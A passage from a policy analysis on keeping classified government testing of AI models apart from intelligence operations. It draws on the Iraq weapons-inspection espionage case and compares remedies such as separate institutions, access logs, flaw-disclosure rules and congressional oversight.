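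US intelligence agencies also used the inspections for their own purposes. In January 1999, US officials told The New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that US agencies had eavesdropped on the Iraqi military for about three years through equipment hidden in the commission's remote monitoring system, without telling the commission.

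By then the inspections had stopped. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. The targets included security organisations that the inspectors had studied because of their role in hiding weapons. UN weapons inspectors did not resume work in Iraq under the Security Council's disarmament mandate until November 2002.

Iraq was also to blame for that gap. It had obstructed the inspectors for years and had ended most of its cooperation months before the newspaper reports. But the reports confirmed Iraq's long-standing accusation and weakened the commission when it needed support from other governments.

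The case is hard because the inspectors needed intelligence from governments, and would probably have missed more of what Iraq was hiding without it. Excluding intelligence agencies altogether would have protected the commission's reputation but made its inspections less effective. American officials could also reasonably say that information about a hostile army protected their pilots, who were patrolling Iraqi airspace.

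The Security Council replaced the commission with UNMOVIC in December 1999. UNMOVIC's staff worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from national agencies but insisted that information flow only to the inspectors. The inspectors could therefore use what the agencies knew without working for them, which answers much of the claim about expertise.

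An AI developer that sends a model to a classified facility can't see everything that happens to it there, much as Iraqi officials could not see what the monitoring equipment contained. But unlike Iraq's government, developers aren't hostile, and most of them want to sell to the Pentagon. They can also withdraw access, which Iraq could do only at the risk of being bombed.

### Remedies compared

Five remedies could keep testing apart from operations. They restrict different things, and none is enough alone.

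| Remedy | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate institutions | A civilian body holds the model, and intelligence staff help with tests there | Staff remember what they learn |
| Written limits on use | The access agreement allows testing only | Outsiders may be unable to check or enforce it |
| Logs | A record of who used the model and what they asked it to do | They don't show what people later do with the answers |
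| Rules on disclosing flaws | Testers must report flaws to whoever can fix them | Some flaws take years to fix |
| Legislative oversight | Committees with security clearances examine secret uses | They depend on what agencies tell them |

Separate institutions give the most protection because they put the model out of operational staff's reach. The United States considered something similar in 2013, when a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its defensive and offensive directorates in 2016, on the theory that people who know how to attack make better defenders. That theory has some merit, but it is also why a promise to keep defensive and offensive staff apart inside the NSA would be hard to trust.

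The Commerce Department's institute is the obvious place for separate testing, but its budget is small and its taskforce already includes the NSA and the Pentagon. Private auditors could share the work. In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They agreed the date with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

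The pledge is voluntary, and the auditors have no set date to finish. The published deadlines neither require nor forbid the auditors to share their findings with intelligence agencies. Auditors will find it harder to convince foreign customers of their independence if the head of American intelligence appears to supervise the arrangement, even if he never sees a report.

Written limits are the easiest remedy to adopt. An agreement could bar testers from running the model against systems outside the test, keeping a copy or transferring it to another office. A developer would struggle to prove a breach inside a classified facility, and its main response would be to refuse access to its next model, which the largest developers may feel unable to do. An independent official, such as an agency's inspector general, therefore needs to check that testers follow the limits.

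That official could check access logs. According to press reports, the unpublished US framework already requires detailed logs to protect the models from theft. The same logs could show that someone had used a model to target a foreign network, but not that a tester had remembered a flaw and mentioned it to a colleague.

A rule on disclosing flaws would deal with that problem directly, because a flaw is of little use against a system whose owner has fixed it. In 2017 the US government published its rules for deciding whether agencies report a flaw to the system's maker or keep it for intelligence work. The rules favour disclosure but let agencies keep some flaws. Under these rules, agreements with private partners may also restrict what the government can disclose, so a badly written testing agreement could keep a flaw secret.

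Keeping software flaws secret can cause harm. The NSA had long used a flaw in Microsoft Windows before hackers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting it and published the tool in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many computers still lacked it. In May, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disrupt organisations around the world, including British hospitals.

A stricter rule for AI tests could require testers to report every flaw to the maker of the affected product, with no option to keep it secret. They would have a fixed period to do so, such as the 90 days that many security researchers allow before publishing. A general rule would also be more practical than debating each case, now that one model can find thousands of serious flaws. The rule would need an exception for weaknesses that an ordinary update cannot repair, such as those found in December.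 For these, the government could privately warn the operators of the most important systems, and an independent body could set a date for telling the public more.

Legislators have the authority to examine what agencies conceal from everyone else. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to brief Congress on its progress with each stage of its model assessment framework. Congress could also require agencies to report each operational use of a model or flaw they had obtained through testing. An agency might omit a case, but its officials would then be misleading the committees that approve its budget.

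The most useful immediate step would be for the administration to publish the requirements on use that Executive Order 14409 calls for. These are still secret and may already limit agencies to testing. Publishing them would have almost no downside, since it would reveal nothing about a model or the benchmark's questions, and it would let developers and allied governments know what they were agreeing to.
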